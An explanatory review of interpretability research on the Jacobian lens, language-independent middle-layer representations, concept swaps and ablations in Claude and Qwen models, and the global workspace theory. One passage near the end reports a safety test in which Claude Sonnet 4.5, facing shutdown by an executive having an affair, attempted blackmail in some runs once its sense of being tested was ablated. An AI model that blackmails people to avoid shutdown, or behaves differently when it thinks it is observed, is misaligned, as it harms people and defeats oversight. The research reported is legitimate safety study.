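It's unclear how many models show this sequence. Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review the paper, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports an attempt to repeat the paper's tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. The results on arithmetic and on planning rhymes didn't replicate, which the reviewer thinks could be because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

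The list of values also doesn't show how the model did each step. When Gurnee and colleagues broke down Sonnet 4.5's activations on the same sum into J-lens vectors, they found "doubled" but never a separate 2. The model seems to have merged "times" and "2" into one operation.

### Why a derivative and a regression differ

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the later layers with a linear map, but on the Mars prompt the tuned lens ranked "red" first at depths where the J-lens showed "color" and then "Mars". The tuned lens is a form of regression, so it learns which outputs tend to accompany an activation across many texts, including conclusions the model has yet to draw. The review argues that the J-lens largely avoids this because it uses a derivative, which describes the effect of an extremely small change. Strengthening "Mars" by a tiny amount is not enough to trigger the further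 processing that leads from Mars to its colour, so it mainly makes the word "Mars" more likely.

A second difference lies in how the two methods treat the rest of the prompt. The derivative with respect to one activation holds the activations at other positions in the same layer fixed. Regression does not. Suppose that a number $y$ in the final activation depends on a number $x$ at the position of interest and on a number $c$ at another position, and that $c$ tends to rise with $x$:

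$$y = rx + sc, \qquad c = tx + \text{noise}$$

The derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is $r$. Regressing $y$ on $x$ alone gives $r + st$, because it attributes to $x$ effects that come from $c$. In texts about Mars, words such as "rust" or "desert" at other positions might also make "red" more likely, and a regression would attribute part of their influence to the activation for Mars.

The argument about tiny changes needs a qualification. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the average of the current and later final-layer activations as a function $f$ of a single activation $h$. If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

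$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_f(h)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The left side is the average derivative, and the right side is the slope of the best linear regression. The proof that they are equal uses integration by parts to rewrite the average derivative as $-\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,s(h)^\top]$, where $s$ is the gradient of the log density of $h$. For a Gaussian, $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, and substituting this gives the regression slope.

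The result holds however nonlinear $f$ is, so nonlinear processing in the later layers cannot by itself make the two maps differ. For them to differ, the activations must also be non-Gaussian, other positions must contribute, or the two methods must have different targets. The targets do differ, because the tuned lens fits only the next-token prediction while the J-lens also covers later positions.

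Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that real activations depart from the Gaussian case enough to matter. The researchers built a "template lens", which gives each word $w$ the direction

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average activation just before the model would naturally write $w$, $\mu$ is the average over all words, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. By the same identity, these directions should approximate J-lens vectors. In early layers, however, the template lens sometimes showed the final answer too soon, as the tuned lens does.

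### How well each lens recovers hidden steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts: two-step factual questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming poetry, and text with typos. In each set, the model has to work out a known concept that doesn't appear in the prompt and isn't the next token. A lens recovers the concept at $k$ if the concept's token is among the lens's top $k$ tokens in at least one layer. They combined the results for a range of $k$ into one score, and a lens that always ranks the concept first gets a score of 1.

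The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on associations and poetry it recovered almost nothing. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token was unlikely to show the concept. Removing or swapping the J-lens vectors also had larger effects on the model's answers.

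The order changes if the lenses are judged by how well they predict the model's next token. On that test, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore better for finding when a model's answer becomes fixed, while the J-lens or, in later layers, the logit lens is better for seeing the steps before the answer.

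The logit lens recovered many of the same concepts as the J-lens, but usually at later layers. On the Mars prompt, it produced only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before 58% depth. After that, it showed Mars and then red at about the same layers as the J-lens. The scores only partly reflect this difference because they count a concept found at any layer.

According to the review, most of the J-lens's gain in these scores comes from counting effects on later tokens. Versions that measured the effect on a single token position did only slightly better than the logit lens, partly because models often retrieve information before it is needed. Given "Michael Jordan", a model may retrieve "basketball" even though it is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that covers later tokens is therefore more likely to rank "basketball" highly than one that covers only the next token.

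The paper treats this choice as less important and describes its results as fairly consistent across versions. According to the review, the paper's researchers also said that even the single-token version gives better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers, where the scores would not reflect the improvement.

"Later tokens" may often mean only the next few. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position affects each later one and found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs link a position to its own output or to one just after it. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. The lens was better at showing the correct intermediate concepts when it was built from only the 10 to 20% of positions with the strongest effects. The researchers also tried to separate short-range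 prediction from the reading of concepts, either by removing each position's effect on its own output or by keeping only that effect. The two abilities improved or worsened together.

This concentration may help explain why the J-lens needs so little data. On Sonnet 4.5, it beat both other lenses with as few as 10 prompts. The reviewer's team reproduced the multilingual and typo results on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts. They also fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with four prompts, which took about an hour on eight H200 chips.

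### Early layers and longer concepts

In roughly the first third of a model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. In Sonnet 4.5 they are most useful between about 38% and 92% depth, after which they show the next output token instead. The early layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form that the lens can't pick up.

There is evidence for both explanations. At least some of the early noise comes from the lens. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the J-lens's errors as a linear approximation grow with the distance to the output, so it should work worst in the earliest layers. *U-Space* (2026) describes Blank and colleagues' R-lens, which computes the derivatives with a modified backward pass so that fewer errors build up, and which gives cleaner readouts from earlier layers.

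The model's activations seem to change at about the depth where the readouts become clear. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. They measured this from the activations, without using the lens.

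All three lenses are also limited to naming concepts that have a token of their own. The J-lens shows "prompt injection" as two separate words and "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". In a test on 126 multi-step questions, it became much worse at recovering the hidden concept as the concept's name grew from one token to four. The R-lens has the same limit because it uses the same vocabulary, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes.

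The template lens did about equally well at every length, because researchers can build a direction for any word. But they have to choose the words in advance (Anthropic's list had about 12,700), and each direction takes a few hundred runs of the model to build. Ghandeharioun and colleagues avoid needing a list by patching an activation into a second prompt and letting the model continue.

Even with a larger vocabulary, a readout would not make clear how its words relate. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", a person can guess that the model represents the number of legs on a spider, but the lens gives only the three words. Some readouts make no sense, even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, from concepts without a single-token name, or from real content that people fail to recognise.

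## Do middle layers represent meaning independently of language?

Middle layers represent meaning in a way that is largely independent of language. They represent a word and its translations similarly, and a model can translate correctly from an activation averaged over several languages. But in models trained mostly on English, the shared representation often looks closest to English, and researchers disagree about how much of that closeness comes from the model and how much from the tools they use to measure it.

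The hypothesis behind this work is that a model processes text in three stages. The early layers process text in a particular language, the middle layers work with concepts shared by all the model's languages, and the last layers turn the result into words of the required language. This would help explain how a model that has read little Chinese can use what it learned from English when it works in Chinese.

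### English words in a Chinese task

An influential early test, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), used Llama-2, which Meta trained on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. In other tasks, the model repeated a Chinese word or filled a gap in a Chinese sentence. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so that they could apply the logit lens at the prompt's last token and compare the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent at every layer.

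For "fleur", the lens showed "flower" in the middle layers and the correct answer, 花, only near the end. Translation and gap-filling followed this pattern in all three sizes of Llama-2. In the largest, which has 80 layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability up to layer 40. The English word dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word from layer 71.

This looks as if Llama-2 translates into English first and then into Chinese, but Wendler and colleagues argue for something weaker. They measured how much of an activation $h$ lies in directions that affect the lens's output, a quantity they call token energy:

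$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Here $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, and $v$ is the number of tokens. A typical token's own vector has an energy of about 100%, but the activations stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30%. The middle layers therefore hold a great deal that the logit lens can't show. The researchers conclude that the model works in a "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages, so "flower" is the nearest available label and ranks first.

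When the model only had to repeat a word, the detour through English was weaker. For Chinese it disappeared, and the probability of the Chinese word rose at least as early as that of the English one. Tokenization may be the reason, since all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

### A shared space for languages, code and images

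*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on ordinary text and on inputs other than language. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region integrates meaning from the different senses. The first test, which did not use a lens, compared activations for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences did, and the difference was greatest in the middle layers. This held for Llama-2 and Llama-3, for the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2, and for BLOOM, whose training text has no dominant language.

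They then applied the logit lens to Llama-3 as it read 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. Between layers 17 and 31, the English translation of the next token was more probable than the Chinese token. English words also appeared when the input was not a human language. At the commas in Python lists, Llama-2's middle layers favoured "and", which is how an English speaker might continue a list. When the image model LLaVA processed blocks of a single colour, the nearest token in some middle layers was the right colour word slightly more than 20% of the time, which is far above chance given the size of the vocabulary.

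To find out whether models use this space, the researchers steered Llama-3 with the difference between its activations for "Good" and "Bad". Steering with these English words changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as steering with their Spanish and Chinese equivalents. In another test, the model had to complete "4=1+". Steering with the difference between English number words made it write 2 instead of 3, and it then added "+1" to make the sum correct. At the best steering strength, this worked in more than 90% of cases. The model took the changed number into account in what it wrote next, which it would not have done if steering had only altered one output token.

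*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that changed a model's Chinese answer by editing its internal representations of English words. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small), the model answered 大 (big). In its middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. The researchers swapped the activation's components along the lens vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", leaving the rest unchanged, and the model then answered 长 (long).

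Changing the vector for "big" produced a different Chinese word, which should not have happened if the vector only promoted an English word. The vector therefore seems to carry a concept that later layers can express in Chinese. The lens also showed the word "Chinese", which suggests that the model represents the required language separately. However, this evidence comes from a single prompt, and because the lens labels vectors with tokens, it can't show whether the concept itself is English or only has an English label.

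### Averaging a concept over several languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested directly whether a model separates concepts from languages. If it does, its activation for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ should be roughly the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$. Averaging over $k$ languages then leaves the concept intact:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

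If each language instead has its own version of the concept, the average should be a mixture that the model can't use.

The researchers prompted Llama 2 7B to translate a word such as "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian into various other languages, and averaged the activations at the word's last token across these prompts. They then prompted the model to translate a different word, such as "lemon", from French into Chinese, and replaced the activations at the French word's position with the averaged ones, from a chosen layer onward. When the replacement started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model assigned high probability to the Chinese word for "book".

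Averaging activations across languages even worked better than using activations from a single language pair. Averaging over different example prompts in one language pair did not help in the same way, so the improvement came from combining languages. A possible weakness is that Chinese was both an input language and the output language, so the average included an activation for the correct answer. But the model could also write good French definitions from averages that included no French. The translation result held for five other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B.

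The experiment is strong evidence against a separate representation for each input language, but it can't distinguish a neutral shared space from an English-centred one. If a model mapped every language's word for "book" to a representation close to that of the English word, the average would also be close to it and would translate just as well. Dumas and colleagues also tested only simple, picturable nouns, not words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

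### When the model settles on a language

If a model represents concepts and languages separately, it can determine them at different layers. In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues took the last token's activations from a prompt whose correct answer was "book" in Italian and patched them into a prompt whose correct answer was "lemon" in Chinese. Patching at layer 11 or earlier did not change the answer. From layer 12 the model output the Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 16 the Italian for "book". The model had therefore determined the output language before the concept reached the last token.

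Newer models show the same order. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) chose texts that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then patched the last-token activation from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they also patched in activations from unrelated texts. If these work as well as the activation from the matching text, the patch carries no information about the particular text.

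In Gemma 3 4B, patches from prompts that asked for English switched the output to English at around layer 16. At that point, patches from matching and unrelated texts both raised the translation score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 28.5 points. One layer later, patches from the matching text began to score higher. On multiple-choice reading questions, patching from a correct run in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while patches from unrelated questions stayed near the 25% expected by chance.

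| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related non-English languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% depth | 50% depth | 71% depth |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% depth | 59% depth | 88% depth |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% depth | 44% depth | 75% depth |

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as a default towards English. But those patches came from prompts that requested English, so they may have carried that request. Switches to other languages mostly came only around layers 22 to 24 of Gemma's 34, and in fewer cases, which gives the default interpretation some support. However, several of those languages were rare or closely related to the alternative, such as Swedish and Norwegian. Dumas and colleagues found a switch to Italian at layer 12 of 32, so switches to languages other than English don't always come late in the model.

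The order may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall by Fierro and colleagues in which the content came before the language.

### Does the lens favour English?

English words could rank highly simply because the logit lens favours some tokens whatever the text. It scores token $t$ by

$$h \cdot u_t = \lVert h\rVert\,\lVert u_t\rVert\cos(h, u_t)$$

so a token with a longer vector gets a higher score for the same positive cosine. Wendler and colleagues report that the token vectors in Llama-2 70B have an average length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23, and that the activations have a length of about 90. If two tokens both have a cosine of 0.1 with an activation, a vector one standard deviation longer adds $90 \times 0.1 \times 0.23 \approx 2.1$ to the score, which makes that token about eight times as probable.

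Whether vector length favours English depends on the model. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports that tokens from languages with more training data have longer vectors, and that dividing scores by vector length can remove words in the wrong language from the top ten. But it finds long vectors for both English and Chinese, so length would not explain why English words score higher than Chinese ones. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that less probable tokens in GPT-2 tend to have longer vectors, which would favour rare words over common ones.

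*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) finds that some directions in the unembedding matrix mainly encode frequent tokens, so an activation that lies partly along them could also raise the scores of common words regardless of what the activation represents. Wu and colleagues met a similar bias when they used the lens to identify a person's role in a sentence. In Llama-3, "agent" nearly always scored above "recipient" and "theme", and the correct role came first only after they subtracted each word's average probability.

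A general bias towards English would raise the probability of "table" as well as "flower". It could explain why "flower" outranks 花, but not why "flower" outranks thousands of other English words. The objection therefore weakens the evidence that the shared space is English more than it weakens the evidence that the model has found the right concept.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) show in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* how much the results depend on the decoding tool. They applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a classifier to the same activations in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The classifier fits a Gaussian distribution to activations from texts in each language, then estimates which language a new activation most resembles. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two tools did. The logit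 lens and the classifier differed especially clearly between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers.

The other tools have biases too. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it tends to skip ahead to the output, which could hide an English stage. The classifier is trained on activations labelled by input language, so it may pick up traces of the prompt's language even where the model is working with a concept shared across languages. No one has an independent record of the "internal language" to check these tools against, and Bayazit and colleagues don't claim that any of them is right.

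### Models trained on other languages

English often doesn't appear in the middle layers of models trained mainly on other languages, which suggests that it has no special role in language models generally. Wu and colleagues found that Baichuan-2's middle layers leaned towards Chinese even when processing English text. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compares Llama with two models trained on more Japanese. On Japanese tasks, Llama's middle layers showed English. Swallow, which had additional training in Japanese, showed a noticeable amount of Japanese, and LLM-jp, trained on both languages, showed almost no English when it repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences.

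These results link the language in the middle layers to the training data, but they don't answer the objection about frequency, because Chinese tokens are the most common in a mainly Chinese model. Models trained on a more balanced mix of languages are more informative. No language clearly dominated BLOOM's middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning, yet translations still produced similar activations. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its features were shared most widely across languages in layers 5 and 6, as in a comparable model trained with English. A shared space therefore doesn't require English or any other dominant language.

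Models trained on several languages can still lean towards English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) used the logit lens on French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences and found that words carrying much of the meaning first appeared in a form close to English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) reports that Schut and colleagues found English about 50% of the time in Aya-23 and about 70% in Gemma-2 27B, which suggests that more balanced training reduces the lean without removing it.

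Some evidence that middle layers favour English doesn't depend on the unembedding matrix. Schut and colleagues steered models more effectively with vectors computed from English than with vectors computed from the language of the text, though Wu and colleagues found the two about equally effective. In DeepSeek-V3, Acevedo and colleagues found that activations for English sentences tended to predict those for their translations better than the reverse. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that representations of five languages become more similar towards the middle layers of Llama-3 8B, but to different degrees. The most plausible account is that languages share a representation space, some less fully than others, and that this space lies closer to the languages a model has seen most.

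## Does the model use the concepts read from its middle layers?

The model uses these concepts for some tasks. When researchers replace one concept in the middle layers with another, the model's answer often changes to match the new concept. On other tasks, the model performs as before, even when a lens clearly shows the relevant concept. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and an attempt to repeat them on an open-weight model had mixed results.

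### Swapping one concept for another

The experiments use J-lens vectors, the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to tokens at each layer. A layer has more of these vectors than an activation has numbers, so a combination of enough of them can usually reproduce any activation. To pick out a special part of the activation, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time, in positive amounts. The J-space at a layer is the set of all points

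$$\sum_{t \in S} c_t v_t, \qquad c_t \ge 0,\quad |S| \le k$$

where $v_t$ is the J-lens vector for token $t$, $S$ is a set of tokens, and $k$ is usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point, which the researchers find approximately with a step-by-step search. Whatever is left over is the remainder.

To swap a source concept $s$ for a target $t$, they put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. This gives the amounts of the two vectors, $c_s$ and $c_t$, that together best approximate the activation $h$. They then exchange the two amounts and leave everything else in the activation alone:

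$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

The size of the change depends on $c_s - c_t$, so a swap does little if the source concept was barely present.

One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At intermediate layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" at every token position, then let the rest of the model run as usual. The model's top answer changes from 8 to 6. The swap adds "ant", and the later layers supply the fact that ants have six legs.

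A swap can also change what the model plans to write. Given a line of verse ending in "night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a second line ending in "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model began that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model must have used the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it. Editing English-labelled vectors can also redirect an answer in another language, as the Chinese antonym swap showed.

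Gurnee and colleagues tested this more systematically by writing 50 two-step questions like the spider one and swapping each hidden concept for a random alternative of the same kind. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top output. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### Does the hidden concept come before the answer?

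These successes would be weaker evidence if the "spider" vector already contained some of "8". Swapping in "ant" would then also swap in some of "6", and the model wouldn't need to use the animal. To check, the researchers compared swaps of the hidden concept with direct swaps of the answer, applying each over different ranges of layers. If swapping the concept worked only because it also swapped the answer, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. Instead, swaps of the hidden concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier.

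Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a subtler alternative in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might represent a general "Frenchness" and, separately, the need for a capital city. Adding the two could give Paris without the model identifying France as a step. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the hidden concept (here, France) worked much better than swapping the answer, which Nanda takes as good evidence against the alternative.

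Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia made the same comparison in Qwen 3.6 27B and got the opposite result. Swapping the hidden concept had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always had a larger one. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris are related closely enough for simple addition to work. There is therefore good evidence that Claude takes two separate steps, but whether Qwen does is still an open question. The team did replicate the results on multilingual prompts, including the effects of swaps, and also found a weak effect on which item the model named when asked to think of one.

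### The J-space and the rest of the activation

A successful swap shows that J-lens vectors can affect an answer, but other directions for the same concept might work just as well. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe direction for each hidden concept without using the lens. The direction for China, for example, was the average activation over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different things about it, minus the average over all the hidden concepts. They split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder, then repeated the swaps with each part on 90 two-step questions.

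In a similar test, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model said "Soccer", and after a swap it said "Rugby". For this test, they took each concept's direction from the activation just before the model answers a request to talk about that concept, and they rescaled all the changes to the same size.

| What the researchers swapped | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first | Naming an item: new item in the top five |
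|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 60% | 88% |
| J-space component of the direction | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space amounts held fixed | 6% | 0% |

Changing the remainder alone still altered 28% of the answers to two-step questions (second-to-last row). That fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space amounts at their original values through the later layers (last row). Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to come from later layers using it to write the new concept into the J-space.

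The J-space component typically accounts for only 10–15% of each direction's variance in the two-step test and 6–7% in the naming test. For whole activations, its share is never more than 10% beyond what an equal number of random vectors would explain. A small component can still matter if later layers respond to it strongly. When the researchers fed single directions into the next layer's MLP, J-lens vectors from the middle layers produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. This is only a rough guide to the effect on real text, where the MLP's response also depends on the rest of the activation.

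Some of the J-space's advantage comes from how the researchers defined it. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that we should expect the J-lens to find vectors with large effects inside the model, even if those vectors have little else in common. But this doesn't explain why putting the "ant" vector into the legs question produces "6", since a vector selected only for promoting its own word should make the model say "ant".

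### One concept, several uses

If later layers share a single representation of France, the same edit to it should change the answers to many different questions about France. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of France with that of China, using the same edit for prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

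They extended the test to countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the count to 101 trials. At the original strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for number words. It worked some of the time for months and rarely for animals. The evidence for a widely shared representation is therefore strong for countries and much weaker for the other categories.

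Most failures involved concepts that the lens had shown only weakly before the swap. This fits the swap formula, in which a small $c_s$ usually means a small change. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number words.

Swaps can work on numbers that the model has just calculated. In the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, replacing the intermediate result 21 with 63 changed the top answer to 133, and replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70. The first swap gave a larger answer because the 63 still had to be doubled before adding 7. Swapping the original 4 or 17 did almost nothing, which suggests that the model did the first addition outside the J-space.

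### Naming a language and writing in it

A model can use the same fact through the J-space in some tasks and without it in others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages in Spanish and other languages, followed by different kinds of questions. Across the tokens of each question, they swapped the passage's language for another in the J-space. When they swapped Spanish for French, Claude said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour".

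Yet when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens readout about equally often for every kind of task. Someone monitoring the readout could not have told from the word "Spanish" whether the model was using that representation.

The swap left the passage unchanged, so the model may have continued in Spanish just by attending to the Spanish text. A second experiment avoids this problem by applying the swap at every position. The researchers gave the model text with lines of roughly equal length. The model has to track this length to break the next line in the right place. They replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties.

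- When the model continued the text, numbers were absent from the lens and the swap didn't move the line break.
- When asked how long a line was, it answered 46 normally and 65 after the swap.
- When asked for the first letter of the line's length, its answer changed from F to S, as in "forty" and "sixty".

The model had the information in every case, but it represented the count in the J-space only when it had to report the count or use it in a further step.

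Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. It's a useful description of these examples, but it predicts little so far. They say they can't tell in advance whether a new task will need the J-space, and suggest that "automatic" in a language model could be defined as not needing it. It would then be true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space.

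### Removing the J-space

Ablation tests the J-space as a whole. At each token position, the researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. They did not remove components along the vectors of the ten tokens the model was most likely to write next, to avoid simply blocking its answer.

When the ablation covered the widest range, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. The ablation changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less. In a broader set of 14 tasks on Sonnet 4.5, even the widest ablation had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment or grammar, or finding an answer in a given text. But it reduced performance on translation, summarisation, analogies, trivia questions and sonnets to well below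 that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

This pattern doesn't separate reasoning from writing very clearly. Most of the tasks the model still did well after the ablation need only a short label or a phrase copied from the text, while most of those it did worse on require it to find its own words. The lens also covers words the model may write later, so an ablation that spares only the most likely next tokens could still remove words the model was about to need. A test on school mathematics problems gives better evidence that the ablation harms reasoning. The ablation did much more damage when the model had to answer at once than when it could write out its working. If the J-space normally holds intermediate results, writing them out would help because the model could then read them from the text.

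Removing selected concepts can change a model's behaviour in a safety test. One scenario gives Sonnet 4.5 information that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Normally, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. After researchers removed vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

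Nanda considers this weaker evidence than the swaps, because the ablation also makes the model less likely to write those words. If the model doesn't write "this is a test" in its reasoning, it may behave differently because it can't read that sentence back. Nanda still expects some real effect, since the original model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

In Qwen, Nanda's team found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the lens output for ambiguous sentences, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and other wordplay, but ablating them had little effect. Nanda calls the results preliminary and notes that steering sometimes just breaks a model.

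### Three depth bands

The swaps and ablations target the middle of the model because Gurnee and colleagues find that J-lens vectors behave like a shared store of concepts there. They divide the model into early, middle and final bands at about 38% and 92% depth, where the readouts change.

The layers fell into three blocks when compared by whether tokens with similar J-lens vectors at one layer also had similar vectors at another. In the middle block, the lens's top token often stayed the same from one position to the next, as one would expect of an idea that lasts longer than a single word. The top token changed much more often in the early and final layers. The lens's agreement with the model's next token was close to zero in the early layers, rose slowly through the middle and jumped in the last few layers.

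These measures all depend on the lens, but the blended-country experiment supports the early boundary without using it. The boundaries may be less sharp than the three bands imply. Gurnee and colleagues say that sampling only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and in some models the change was more gradual. Nanda saw two or three overlapping bands in the middle layers of Qwen, and four or five bands in total.

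Even within the middle band, a concept can have different uses at different depths. The researchers gave the model a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" vector between 75% and 92% depth made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it between 38% and 54% had almost no effect when the model was asked for the country described, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Across the test's 63 items, the model apparently used the earlier representation to hold back an answer and the later one to produce it.

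### Is this a global workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised brain systems process information in parallel and mostly unconsciously. According to the theory, a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all these systems for speech, reasoning and planning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels in the J-space, because the model can report its contents, use the same content in several tasks and do routine work without it. The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory, and Anthropic invited their commentary, along with Nanda's and one by Butlin and colleagues.

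They also describe differences between the brain's workspace and the model's. The brain keeps information active through loops of neurons, while a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. Layers and newly written tokens might partly make up for the lack of loops, but the model has no activity of its own between inputs. The theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long-range connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model.

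How much the J-space can hold depends on what researchers count. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, well above the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, but many of those vectors can belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present across the middle layers at any point, and one or two at a single layer. When it read a list of animals, the lens soon showed nearly all 80 words on the list, including ones the model had not read yet, because the model was representing the category.

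Entry into the brain's workspace is also competitive and all-or-none, a process known as ignition. The blended-country experiment is some evidence of a similar switch in Claude. In another test, the model copied a sentence while holding a concept in mind and solving a sum. The concept and the answer to the sum seldom appeared at the same token, and the answer reached the lens's top five in 72% of trials, down from 95%. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this suggests limited capacity, but say it's unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human brain.

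Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a set of representations that Claude can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single system whose current contents influence what enters next. Separate mechanisms might make some representations available for arithmetic and others for creative writing. The theory also requires specialised modules for the workspace to connect, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found them.

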